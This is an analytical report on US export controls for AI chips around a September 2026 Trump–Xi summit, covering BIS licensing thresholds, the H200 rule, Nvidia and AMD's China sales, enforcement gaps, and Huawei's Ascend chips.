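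Beijing had continued to complain about the controls in public. 凤凰网 quotes an earlier statement by Lin Jian, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, who accused Washington of repeatedly tightening chip controls and coercing other countries into suppressing China's chip industry. According to the same article, senior Chinese officials alluded to American technology restrictions on other occasions, saying that the two countries should each develop their strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other. These complaints do not show that China asked for a particular change during the visit.

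Xi's public remarks at the White House were even vaguer. He said he hoped Chinese companies would be "treated fairly" in the United States, and Kok and Lim quote him saying that competition should be "a race of catching up with one another". Either phrase could be a protest against chip controls, but the first could just as well refer to tariffs or limits on Chinese investment, and the second could apply to almost any dispute with Washington.

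Before the formal talks, Trump said that the two sides would discuss "security, technology, and 'super intelligence'", which is broad enough to include chips. Two days earlier, he had told the United Nations General Assembly that the United States was leading China in AI "by a lot" and would keep its lead, according to Roll Call's *Amid surreal scenes, Trump flashes force and ‘friendship’ with China’s Xi* (2026). This suggests that he did not want to give up an advantage, but he was talking about the AI race, not about what he would tell Xi.

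The public record of 24 September is also thin for a state visit. American television networks were refusing to provide footage in protest at a White House ban on CNN, MS Now and Politico, so they did not carry the two presidents' remarks live. The White House issued no immediate readout of the meeting.

The state dinner that evening was also an obvious opportunity to talk informally. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Lisa Su, the chief executive of AMD, sat at the main table with Trump, Xi and their wives, 彭 reported. In May, American executives had used a meeting with the two leaders to talk about their companies' problems. Even if Huang or Su raised chip sales over dinner, that would not have been a negotiation.

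### The strongest claim the evidence supports

US and Chinese officials very probably did not bargain over American chip controls in the September trade talks, and neither government announced a change to the controls. We don't know whether Xi privately asked Trump for relief or, if he did, what Trump answered.

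## Which chip restrictions stayed in force?

Nearly all the restrictions were still in force on 24 September 2026, when Trump and Xi held their formal talks. An American company still needed a licence to sell China a data-centre chip above set levels of computing power. BIS would normally refuse a licence for the strongest chips, including Nvidia's Blackwell generation, but in January it had opened an easier route for the H200 and similar chips. Separate controls covered high-bandwidth memory, chipmaking equipment and sales to companies on the Entity List. The system had two large gaps. Smugglers could send chips on to China from other countries, and Chinese companies could rent chips in foreign data centres.

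### How BIS tests a chip

Whether a chip needs a licence depends mainly on its total processing performance and its performance density. BIS set out how to calculate both in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), and its January 2026 rule on the H200 uses the same measure of processing performance.

AI chips spend most of their time multiplying two numbers and adding a third. BIS counts each of these steps as two operations, as manufacturers do on their data sheets. The seller takes the highest speed the manufacturer claims and multiplies it by the bit length, which is the number of binary digits in the numbers the chip multiplies:

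total processing performance = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second × bit length

Bit length matters because a chip can usually process 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. In BIS's example, a chip scores 4,800 with either 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits. Those figures already count each step as two operations. If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the highest score counts.

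BIS uses a chip's speed without sparsity, a technique that lets many AI chips skip some of the zeros in their data. Manufacturers often advertise the speed with sparsity, so the figure on a data sheet can be twice the one BIS uses.

Performance density is total processing performance divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres, counting only logic circuits made with modern, non-planar transistors. Without this measure, a company could sell China many small, efficient chips that each stayed under the performance limit but together did the work of a large one. A hypothetical chip with a total processing performance of 2,000 would need a licence if it measured 300 square millimetres, giving a density of 6.7, but not if it measured 800, giving a density of 2.5.

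A data-centre chip comes under the control if it fits any row of this table:

| Total processing performance | Performance density | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Upper |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Upper |
| 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 | Lower |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 | Lower |

Gaming chips and others not meant for data centres are exempt below 4,800. Above that, the 2023 rule let sellers notify BIS in advance instead of applying for a licence, though BIS could still require one. The same procedure was open to data-centre chips in the lower tier.

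### What happens to an application for China

China is in Country Group D:5, the list of countries under a US arms embargo. BIS reviews applications to send AI chips to these countries with a presumption of denial unless the January 2026 rule applies.

Licence requirements depend on the buyer's nationality as well as its location. On 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance confirming that a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China still needs a licence wherever it operates, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items to Country Group*. Exporters had asked whether this requirement, which dates from November 2023, survived the administration's decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.

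The controls were much wider on paper than in practice. In June 2026, the official code, as shown in eCFR's *Regional stability*, still required a licence to send upper-tier chips anywhere in the world. That wording came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had promised a year earlier to rescind but had not removed from the code. Baker McKenzie explained that BIS was not enforcing the requirement for buyers located and headquartered outside the embargoed countries and Macau.

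### The January 2026 rule for the H200

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip can exchange data with its memory. The rule names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as chips that qualify. In a press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler argued that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology industry.

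Passing the two tests only gets an application a hearing. The exporter must also satisfy BIS on several other points:

- China's share. The total computing power of a given model sent to China and Macau can be no more than half of what the company has shipped to customers for use in the United States.
- American supply. Exports must not delay orders from US customers or take factory capacity away from chips meant for them.
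- Use. The chips must not go to military or intelligence users, or towards nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and those users must not get remote access to them either.
- Remote customers. If the Chinese buyer will rent out the chips, the exporter must give BIS a list of intended customers from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.
- Testing. An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States must confirm the chips' specifications there before they leave. It can test a sample from each batch.

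If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, for example, it could send China up to 500,000. The limit also makes it hard for Nvidia to go back to designing weaker chips for China alone. A chip with no American sales would have a limit of zero, and according to BIS's summary, the rule applies only to chips already on sale in the United States when it came out.

BIS can check some of these conditions more easily than others. A laboratory can measure a chip's speed, and Nvidia knows how many chips it has sold. But the exporter relies largely on its Chinese customer to report who uses the chips remotely. BIS promised routine checks by "any methods it deems appropriate", without describing them.

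The route also covers only exports from the United States, according to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports of Certain Advanced* (2026). Shipping the same chip to China from a third country still faces a presumption of denial, as does selling it to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary. Alibaba therefore had a better chance of getting a licence for H200s in Hangzhou than at a subsidiary in Singapore.

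### The 25% payment

The BIS rule contains no fee. The 25% payment that Trump announced in December 2025 also covered AMD's MI325X, according to a legal analysis published by JD Supra. The administration appears to collect this payment through a tariff on imported chips, which it introduced alongside the BIS rule. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that the tariff uses the same performance thresholds.

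The United States uses an import tariff to charge for chip exports to China. Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, but to qualify for case-by-case review, they must pass a test in the United States and ship to China from there. They are therefore subject to the tariff when they enter the country. The government may have chosen this method because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

### Was the January rule still in force in September?

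The offer almost certainly remained in force. Lutnick said on 2 September that the administration would "let it go", which could be taken to mean that the offer was over. But he was answering a question about easing the controls further, and he did not announce that BIS would stop accepting applications.

The legal record also suggests that the January rule on H200 exports stayed in force. CustomsMobile, a website that republishes federal trade regulations, still listed all the H200 conditions at its update check on 26 August. On 20 November a BIS spokesperson said the agency's approach to H200 licences was based on the January rule, according to the Associated Press report *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (Huamani and Rugaber, 2026). There is no sign that BIS announced a pause between those dates. In theory it could have stopped applying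 the rule for a few weeks without repealing it, but when it shelved the AI Diffusion Rule that way, it announced the decision publicly.

However, the rule had little practical effect. BIS had approved sales of almost 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties by May, but Kessler told Congress in July that very few H200s had been shipped to China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

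### Four chips compared

The manufacturers' published specifications are enough to work out where each chip stood. Manufacturers already count each multiply-and-add step as two operations, so the calculation is the advertised speed, without sparsity, times the bit length. For the H200, that is 1,979 trillion operations a second × 8 bits = 15,832. The table shows the same calculation for Nvidia's H20 and B200 (a Blackwell chip) and AMD's MI325X.

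| Chip | Speed at 8 bits (trillion operations a second) | Total processing performance | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes a second) | Treatment for China in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Below every threshold, but subject to a special licence requirement |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Case-by-case review |
| AMD MI325X | 2,615 | 20,920 | 6,000 | Case-by-case review |
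| Nvidia B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

The H20 narrowly escapes the general test, with a score 32 points below the 2,400 threshold. The chip measures about 814 square millimetres, which gives it a performance density of 2.9. A density of 3.2 would have brought it under the control. Nvidia designed the H20 to meet the US limits (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China, Clearing Nvidia and AMD*).

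The H20 needed a licence anyway because of the order the government sent Nvidia in April 2025. Officials were probably worried about its memory bandwidth, which matters a great deal for running a trained model. The table shows that the H20 has more than four-fifths of the H200's memory bandwidth, but less than a sixth of its processing performance. The general test does not measure memory, so BIS had to restrict the H20 separately. The government had described the order as indefinite, so the H20 presumably still needed a licence in September 2026, even though Washington had promised to grant such licences.

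The H200 has more than three times the score that triggers the upper tier, so it needs a licence. Its score is also well below the January rule's ceiling of 21,000, but only because BIS ignores sparsity when calculating the score. Nvidia advertises a speed of 3,958 trillion operations per second with sparsity, which would give a score of 31,664 and exceed the ceiling.

AMD's MI325X comes within half a percent of the 21,000 ceiling. BIS seems to have chosen that number to allow exports of that chip, rather than because computing power becomes dangerous at that level.

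The B200 fails both tests by a wide margin. Its score is the same at 4 bits, where it performs 9,000 trillion operations a second, so Nvidia could not get it under the limit by quoting its speed at a different bit length.

China could make up for weaker chips by buying more of them. On paper, 23 H200s have slightly more processing performance than ten B200s, although they would use more electricity and lose some speed passing data between chips. The January rule's limit on volume is therefore at least as important as its limit on each chip's performance.

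### High-bandwidth memory

China needs high-bandwidth memory to build its own AI chips, so BIS controls the memory separately from finished processors. Since December 2024, sellers have needed a licence to send China memory that can transfer more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS's December 5, 2024, Chip Controls*. A hypothetical memory stack that transfers 800 gigabytes a second and covers 110 square millimetres would exceed that limit, at about 7.3 gigabytes a second per square millimetre.

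The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* lets companies from the United States and certain partner countries sell slower memory, with a bandwidth density below 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, without a licence if they meet further conditions. The general memory control was still in the official code in June 2026, and the January rule did not relax it. An American company could therefore apply to sell China an H200 with its memory already inside, while Chinese chipmakers still faced restrictions on buying advanced memory for their own processors.

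### Chipmaking equipment

The equipment controls target China's ability to make its own advanced chips. The code requires a licence to send certain types of machine to China, including some that etch patterns into silicon.

Because foreign companies make many of the same machines, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2024) extended its rules in December 2024 to some equipment made abroad with American technology. However, foreign exporters that are not Chinese-owned do not need a US licence for this equipment if they are based in a country that BIS has exempted or that has equivalent controls of its own. The US therefore relies partly on its allies to restrict these exports.

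BIS tightened controls in this area while relaxing those on the H200. At the end of 2025 it removed three factories in China from a programme that had let them receive certain American goods without individual licences, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's survey, *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

BIS also penalized a large American supplier, Applied Materials. In February 2026 the company and its South Korean subsidiary agreed to pay about $252 million over unlicensed shipments of chipmaking equipment. After BIS put one of its customers on the Entity List, Applied Materials had moved some assembly and testing to South Korea. Its compliance staff wrongly concluded that this made the machines foreign products, outside the usual rules. The penalty was twice the value of the sales, the most the law allows.

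### The Entity List

Sellers may need a licence to supply a company on the Entity List, even with goods that other Chinese companies can buy freely. BIS also controls a wider range of foreign-made chipmaking equipment for listed companies with a "Footnote 5" label.

The list can affect companies with no obvious connection to the United States. In June 2026 BIS fined the German company Bosch about $36 million because two of its German subsidiaries had supplied sensors and software to Huawei. BIS ruled that the German products needed US licences because the plants that made them relied on equipment derived from American technology.

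Existing Entity List listings stayed in force, but the affiliates rule was still suspended. BIS made 143 additions to the list in 2025, some of which may not be Chinese, and none in the first half of 2026, a period Miller & Chevalier calls unusually quiet.

### Smuggling

The simplest way around the controls is to buy chips in a country where sales are legal and secretly send them on to China. BIS calls this diversion. Miller & Chevalier describes enforcement cases involving front companies, false statements about the final user, and ownership structures that hide the real buyer.

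The best-known suspected case of chip diversion in 2026 involved Megaspeed, a Singapore company that uses advanced chips to provide computing power to Chinese customers over the internet. Huamani and Rugaber reported that US authorities were investigating whether it had also diverted restricted Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed was still only under investigation in November, when Bessent publicly complained that the Commerce Department had been slow to put export controls on the company.

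The American chip-design software company Cadence pleaded guilty in 2025 to exporting products without a licence. Its customer was an alias of China's National University of Defense Technology, which was on the Entity List, and BIS found that Cadence had reason to know this. Cadence's penalties and forfeitures came to $140 million. The case involved design tools rather than AI chips, but chip buyers can also use false names.

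The number of chips China gets this way is hard to estimate because successful smuggling leaves no export record. The January rule's laboratory test does not help much, because it checks what a chip can do before it leaves the United States, not where it ends up. BIS received an extra $44 million for enforcement in the 2026 financial year. It requested a further $215 million increase for 2027, which would more than double its enforcement team and suggests the existing team was too small.

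### Chips rented abroad

Renting chips was a bigger gap in the rules because it could be legal. Most export controls apply when someone ships or transfers a product. If a Chinese company rents computing time on Nvidia chips in Malaysia, for example, the chips stay in Malaysia, and their owner does not have to be Chinese.

In September 2026, Chinese companies could rent chips that BIS would almost certainly not let them buy. Because BIS was not enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, a non-Chinese data-centre operator could buy B200s in much of the world without a licence and rent them out. There was no general licence requirement for renting advanced chips to Chinese customers, although some limits remained, including controls on support for military uses.

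Lutnick acknowledged at his press conference on 2 September that one company might lease a data centre and then lease access to another company, and so on until the computing power reached an adversary. He compared enforcement to "whack-a-mole", according to IANS, and hoped that AI would help officials find out who was using American data centres.

BIS guidance from May 2026 allowed "bona fide operators" of data centres to continue, "until further notice", using chips they had obtained without the licence their Chinese ownership required. BIS did not define "bona fide operators", so it was unclear how many data centres could benefit.

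When Xi visited Washington, Chinese companies could still get around the restrictions by renting computing power from data centres in third countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acknowledged that this was possible in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), published in November. The statement accompanied a new rule, which the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote and BIS released. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) explains that the rule requires licences for chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies.

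## What did Nvidia and AMD want from China, and what did they get?

Nvidia and AMD wanted to sell AI chips to Chinese companies again. By the time of the summit, the US government was willing to license some of those sales, but the Chinese government was discouraging its companies from buying. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and AMD's, Lisa Su, sat at the head table at the state dinner on 24 September, but neither company is known to have won any orders as a result.

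### The state dinner

The White House guest list, which appears in ABC News' *Who was invited to China state dinner* (2026), included Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Sundar Pichai of Google, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Tim Cook of Apple. Besides Huang and Su, the chip executives on the list included the heads of Micron, which makes memory chips, and Qualcomm, best known for phone chips.

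For Nvidia and AMD, the officials present probably mattered more. The Chinese guests included He Lifeng, the vice premier who runs the trade talks; Wang Wentao, the commerce minister; and Zheng Shanjie, who heads China's economic planning agency. Bessent, Greer and Lutnick, whose department issues the export licences, attended for the American side.

The Phoenix portal reported that Huang and Su are distant relatives who rarely appear together in public, and raised the question of how much progress either had made towards getting back into the Chinese market. Trump's dinner for Xi was Huang's second such dinner of the year, after the one Xi gave for Trump in May, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia CEO to attend Trump dinner for Xi, source says* (2026). Trump had held only one other state dinner in his second term, for King Charles.

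The main press account of the dinner, the Associated Press report *Trump's state dinner for Xi features sea bass* (Weissert, 2026), did not quote Huang or Su or mention any remarks by them about China. Xi came closest to the subject in public earlier that day, when he said that US companies were welcome in China, as The Korea Times reported. This was a general courtesy that did not commit him to anything on chips.

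### What the Chinese market was worth

The H20 ban had already cost Nvidia $4.5 billion in 2025, and sales did not recover when Washington began issuing licences that July. A few of Nvidia's Chinese customers received licences, but the company recorded no H20 revenue from China in the quarter that ended that month, according to Fortune (2025).

Trump had also asked for a 15% cut of H20 sales. Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, told investors that August that the government had published no regulation to put this into effect, Fortune (2025) reported. Nvidia had permission to sell the chip but had no sales on which to pay the cut. Much the same happened with the H200.

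Nvidia's response was to leave China out of its forecasts. In February 2026, a month after BIS opened the route for the H200, Nvidia told investors that it was assuming no revenue from data-centre computing in China. Nvidia's May forecast and its August forecast made the same assumption. So did the one it issued on 17 November, which TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026) reproduces. The company has beaten the first three:

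| Quarter | Revenue Nvidia forecast, with no China data-centre computing | Actual revenue |
|---|---|---|
| February to April 2026 | $78.0 billion | $81.6 billion |
| May to July 2026 | $91.0 billion | $96.2 billion |
| August to October 2026 | $108.0 billion | $115.8 billion |
| November 2026 to January 2027 | $130.0 billion | Not yet reported |

A year earlier, Nvidia had reported revenue of $57.0 billion for the August to October quarter. Its revenue therefore doubled with almost no contribution from sales in China. The Next Web (2026) concluded in August that Nvidia could lose a market the size of China and still grow.

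That seems right for now, partly because demand elsewhere is so strong that Nvidia can probably find other buyers for chips it can't sell to Alibaba. On the November earnings call, Kress said that every big cloud customer was using its Nvidia chips at full capacity, and that even older chips were becoming more expensive to rent, according to a Chinese translation on the financial site Eastmoney.

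Nvidia has more to lose in the long term. A Chinese company that has rebuilt its systems around Huawei's chips may not come back to Nvidia even if both governments later allow it. Nvidia also cannot count on demand elsewhere continuing to grow this fast.

The forecasts also understate how much Nvidia earns from Chinese demand, because chips that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia count as sales to Malaysia. Nvidia had a good reason to want these rentals to stay legal.

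### The H200 from approval to non-delivery

After Trump approved H200 sales in December 2025 and BIS changed its rules to match, BIS still had to license the exports and China had to let the chips in.

China was slow to respond. Kress told analysts that Nvidia had earned nothing from the approved shipments and did not know whether China would allow the imports, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA expects no China data center revenue even after H200 export approval*. On 22 April 2026, Lutnick told Congress that China had not bought a single H200, according to the Phoenix portal. He said this was because Beijing wanted investment to go into its own chip industry.

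Washington made its biggest offer just before the Beijing summit. It cleared roughly ten Chinese companies, including JD.com and Lenovo, to buy up to 75,000 H200 chips each, according to The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails*.

Ten buyers at 75,000 H200s each would have bought 750,000 chips. At a hypothetical price of $25,000 a chip, those sales would have been worth about $19 billion before the US government took its share, or roughly a sixth of what Nvidia earned in the August to October quarter. By BIS's measure of processing performance, the chips would have given China the equivalent of about 330,000 Blackwell B200s. In practice, the Chinese companies would have got somewhat less computing power, because it takes more H200s, and more links between them, to do the same work as B200s.

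None of the H200 chips had shipped when Trump left Beijing, and six days later China still had not formally approved their import, according to MLex's *Nvidia excludes China data center revenue from outlook amid H200 delay* (2026).

A few H200s seem to have arrived in China over the summer. Nvidia said H200 sales there were less than 1% of its data-centre revenue for the quarter ending in July. That revenue was about $89 billion, so those sales were under $890 million. At the same hypothetical price of $25,000 a chip, that would be fewer than 36,000 H200s, less than half of what a single approved buyer could have ordered.

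Digital Citizen notes that China had already pushed back against some orders for products designed to fit the American limits. Trump and Lutnick both attributed Beijing's reluctance to its wish to develop its own chips. That explanation is plausible, but both men were defending an offer that nobody had taken up, and it suited them to blame China.

Chinese companies were short of computing power and may well have wanted the H200. It would have helped Alibaba or Tencent immediately, whereas the benefits of self-reliance go mostly to the Chinese chip industry and the state. This makes it more likely that the government, not a lack of customers, was holding up the sales.

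By the time Xi reached Washington, the Trump administration had stopped pushing the offer but left it open. On 17 November, Nvidia again left China out of its forecast, this time for the quarter ending in late January 2027.

### AMD's chips for China

AMD's experience was similar to Nvidia's but on a smaller scale, first with the MI308 in 2025 and then with the much stronger MI325X in 2026. Its chips seem to have fared no better in China, since Lutnick included them when he complained in September that the Chinese had not taken up Trump's offer. BIS had approved almost 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips by May, and the H200 alone could account for 750,000 of them, which suggests that AMD's share was small.

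A large Chinese order would have meant more to AMD, though, because AMD is much smaller than Nvidia. AMD's revenue from July to September 2026 was $13.4 billion (Blackwood 2026: *AMD reports third-quarter revenue of $13.4 billion, up 45% Y-Y*). An order for 75,000 chips at $25,000 each would be worth almost $1.9 billion, about 14% of AMD's revenue for the quarter but less than 2% of Nvidia's.

Like Nvidia, AMD was growing quickly anyway. Its data-centre revenue rose 97% in a year to $8.5 billion, according to Su's remarks to analysts (Kovar, 2026, *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*). Much of this came from cloud companies buying AMD's EPYC processors, which are general-purpose server chips rather than AI chips. This gave AMD another fast-growing source of revenue while its AI chips were held up.

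### Would selling chips keep China dependent on American technology?

Huang argues for selling to China on both commercial and strategic grounds. His commercial argument, as The Next Web summarised it in May, is that the United States can sell the H200, keep the revenue and jobs at home, and still hold its lead, because the chip is a generation behind the Blackwell chips that remain off limits.

The strategic argument is that selling chips to China keeps its AI developers dependent on Nvidia. Developers write and tune their software for a particular family of chips, and moving it to another takes time and money. As long as Chinese developers use Nvidia, they have less reason to switch, and Huawei has fewer customers to fund its next chip and find the faults in its current one. On this view, cutting off sales pushes customers toward Huawei. Huang has a financial interest in this conclusion,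 but it could still be right.

Opponents of the sales reply that the chips would improve a rival's AI in the meantime. Senator Chuck Schumer wrote in May that giving China the H200 was "dangerous and threatens our lead in the AI race". The objection is serious because China is short of computing power, which makes each additional chip worth more to it. Chinese companies would also keep the chips, so they could train models on H200s for years while Huawei improved the Ascend, and then switch to it.

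So sales could strengthen Chinese AI and slow Huawei at the same time. The two sides disagree about which effect is bigger. That depends a lot on how many chips China buys and whether it keeps supporting its own chipmakers regardless.

The H200 episode weakens Huang's argument. Selling chips can create dependence only if the customer accepts them, and Beijing appears to have turned most of the H200s away because it did not want to depend on them. It might let in just enough American chips to cover its shortages and protect the rest of the market for Huawei, which would give China the computing power while leaving the United States with little leverage.

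Huang could answer that the controls led Beijing to act this way. After Washington's reversals over the H20, any Chinese company would hesitate to depend on an American supplier. It is impossible to tell from the evidence how much this mattered, because China's policy of replacing foreign chips is older than the controls.

Schumer's fear has not had much of a test either. So few H200s reached China that they can't have done much for its AI.

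### What the companies gained from the dinner

If Huang wanted to sell more H200s, Xi was more useful to talk to at dinner than Trump, who had already approved the sales. Chinese officials were holding up purchases, and Xi could have told them to let the purchases go ahead without any change to American rules or negotiation between the two governments.

Nothing that followed suggests he gave it. Neither government announced any chip purchases. Almost eight weeks later Nvidia was still assuming no data-centre computing revenue from China, which it would have had little reason to do if Beijing had begun approving orders on a large scale. Huang or Su may have made private progress that hasn't shown up in sales, but Huang can no longer follow it up at Nvidia, because he resigned as chief executive and left the board on 12 November.

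Four days after Huang's resignation, the Commerce Department tightened its rules on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, so the dinner did not protect Nvidia's indirect business with China either.

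## Did China stop pressing because its own chips are good enough?

China seems not to have pressed for American AI chips at the September 2026 Washington summit, partly because its own chips, though worse than Nvidia's, were good enough to run many AI models. Beijing also wanted to keep its home market for Chinese chips. But China could not make nearly enough of them, and some of its leading AI companies still depended on Nvidia chips abroad.

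### The self-reliance explanation

After the summit, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested that Beijing had become more relaxed about the controls because it was more confident in its own chip industry. The 2022 rules may have caught China by surprise, he said, but it had since made real progress on a domestic supply chain for advanced chips. Paul Triolo of DGA-Albright Stonebridge thought Beijing was probably satisfied with what its chipmakers had achieved under the controls. Both men spoke to the *South China Morning Post*, and the Phoenix portal carried their remarks in Chinese.

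The consultancy Trivium China had gone further in May, when the Beijing summit also passed without talks on chip controls. Its *Chip export controls absent from China-US summit* (2026) argues that Beijing wants self-reliance wherever Chinese products exist, "even if those alternatives remain inferior for now", and that American controls help by forcing Chinese companies to work with Chinese chips. On this view, Beijing is gaining time for its chipmakers and can tolerate the present controls as long as Washington does not suddenly make them much tighter. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) also describes "reduced urgency" in Beijing about winning relief from the controls.

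None of these analysts claims that Huawei has caught up with Nvidia. Trivium's argument would hold even if Chinese chips were rather poor, while Chan's depends on their getting better. People often run together three different claims:

- Chinese chips are as good as American ones.
- Chinese chips are worse, but good enough for now.
- Beijing would rather protect its own chipmakers than import better chips.

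### What the market shares measure

The market research firm TrendForce forecast that Chinese suppliers would take nearly 80% of China's AI server market in 2026, according to the Phoenix portal. The share of Nvidia, AMD and other foreign suppliers would fall from 34% to 21%.

Chinese companies had nearly 41% of China's market for AI accelerator servers in 2025, according to IDC data in Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026), while TrendForce's numbers imply about 66%. The two firms must be counting different things, so comparing IDC's 41% with TrendForce's 80% would greatly overstate the growth in the Chinese share. On TrendForce's figures, it rose by 13 percentage points.

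Market share can also mislead, because Chinese makers can gain share without shipping more chips. According to IDC figures reported by Tom's Hardware, Nvidia shipped about 2.2 million AI chips to China in 2025, Huawei 812,000, Alibaba's chip company T-Head 256,000 and AMD 160,000. All the Chinese makers together shipped about 1.65 million. If they shipped the same number in 2026 while Nvidia and AMD's combined shipments fell from 2.36 million to 440,000, the Chinese share would rise from 41% to 79%.

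Chinese output did grow. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in the first half of 2026, twice as many as a year earlier, and took 28% of the domestic market, according to the Chinese financial site 中财网's *DeepSeek生产级推理落地 昇腾出货翻倍带动产业链上行* (2026). That puts the total market at about 2 million chips in six months. If the count is comparable with IDC's, Huawei doubled its shipments while the total market ran no faster than its average pace in 2025.

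A survey of 60 executives at Chinese companies, reported by Fortune (2026) in July, found that Nvidia's products remained popular even as Chinese chips replaced some of them. TrendForce attributed the expected fall in Nvidia's share to the difficulty of getting H20s after Beijing urged companies to avoid them. It also cited a forecast by investment bank Bernstein that Nvidia's share would drop from about 40% to about 8% in a year.

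When chips are this scarce, companies buy what they can get. A larger market share for Chinese chips shows that Huawei and its rivals can make AI chips by the hundred thousand and that customers can use them. The sales also pay for the next generation of chips. But the share doesn't show what customers would choose if Nvidia could sell freely, or whether China has enough computing power. It presumably also leaves out the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia and elsewhere.

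DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* forecasts that Chinese companies will ship 2.1 million high-end AI chips for data centres in 2026, more than double the year before, but will have only about 13% of the world market.

### Huawei's chips against Nvidia's

The Ascend 950, Huawei's main AI chip for 2026, performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second at 8 bits, according to Epoch AI, an American research group. Under the US export rules, that equals a total processing performance of 8,000. This is more than three times the H20's score but less than a quarter of the B200's. It is also only about half the score of the H200, which Beijing was turning away.

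Huawei makes two versions of the Ascend 950. The 950PR, which went into mass production early in 2026, can move 1,600 gigabytes of data a second to and from its memory. The 950DT can move 4,000, as much as the H20, but Huawei had scheduled it for the last quarter of the year. When Trump and Xi met in September, the H20 still had two and a half times the memory bandwidth of the 950PR, the version Huawei was selling in large numbers.

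By some measures the 950 is a step backwards. The Council on Foreign Relations pointed out that Huawei's own plans showed its 2026 chip to be less powerful than the previous one, the Ascend 910C. Epoch AI thinks the reason is manufacturing. The Taiwanese company TSMC reportedly made many of the 910C's processors, but Huawei now relies much more on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. Larger pieces of silicon are more likely to contain a defect, so Huawei seems to have shrunk each piece from 665 square millimetres to about 400 to get more working chips out of SMIC's factories. But unlike the 910C, the 950 is built to handle the 8-bit and 4-bit numbers that newer AI models use.

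A chip's peak speed matters less for running a trained model than for training one. Huawei's Ascend 950 handles a substantial part of the live traffic for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). In a two-hour sample DeepSeek published on 1 December, half of all requests got the first piece of an answer within 277 milliseconds. The rest of the answer followed at about 138 tokens, or word fragments, a second. The system was faster because DeepSeek could reuse earlier work on most of the text users sent.

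DeepSeek also compared the 950DT with a rival chip, which 中财网's *DeepSeek昇腾推理规模化落地 国产AI算力商业化提速* (2026) does not name. With few users on the system, the 950DT generated a single answer at 94% of the rival's speed. But each 950DT could handle only 33% as much total work when processing prompts and 42% as much when generating answers. DeepSeek would therefore need two or three times as many chips to do the same work, though a user might notice no difference.

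This is close to an estimate by the analyst Ryan Cunningham. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) examines a leaked transcript in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that four Huawei chips were worth about one of Nvidia's. Cunningham found this ratio reasonable for running models but much too generous to Huawei for training the most advanced ones. The comparisons below include the GB300, a system built around Nvidia's B300 chip.

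| Task or measure | Chips compared | Ascend chips needed to match one rival chip | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth | 950DT and Nvidia B300 | 2 | Epoch AI |
| Writing answers | 950DT and an unnamed rival | 2.4 | 中财网 |
| Reading prompts | 950DT and an unnamed rival | 3 | 中财网 |
| Running models overall | 950DT and Nvidia GB300 | 2.9 to 3.3 | Cunningham |
| Peak speed at 4 bits | 950 and Nvidia B300 | 6.75 | Epoch AI |
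| Training a leading model | 910C or 950DT and Nvidia GB300 | 8 to 10 | Cunningham |

Chinese chips are worse than American ones on every measure in the table, but the evidence supports the claim that they are good enough for running models, especially since Cunningham estimates that Huawei's 950DT uses about as much energy per token as Nvidia's GB300.

### Training on Chinese chips

Training is harder, because thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly and one slow machine can delay the rest. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

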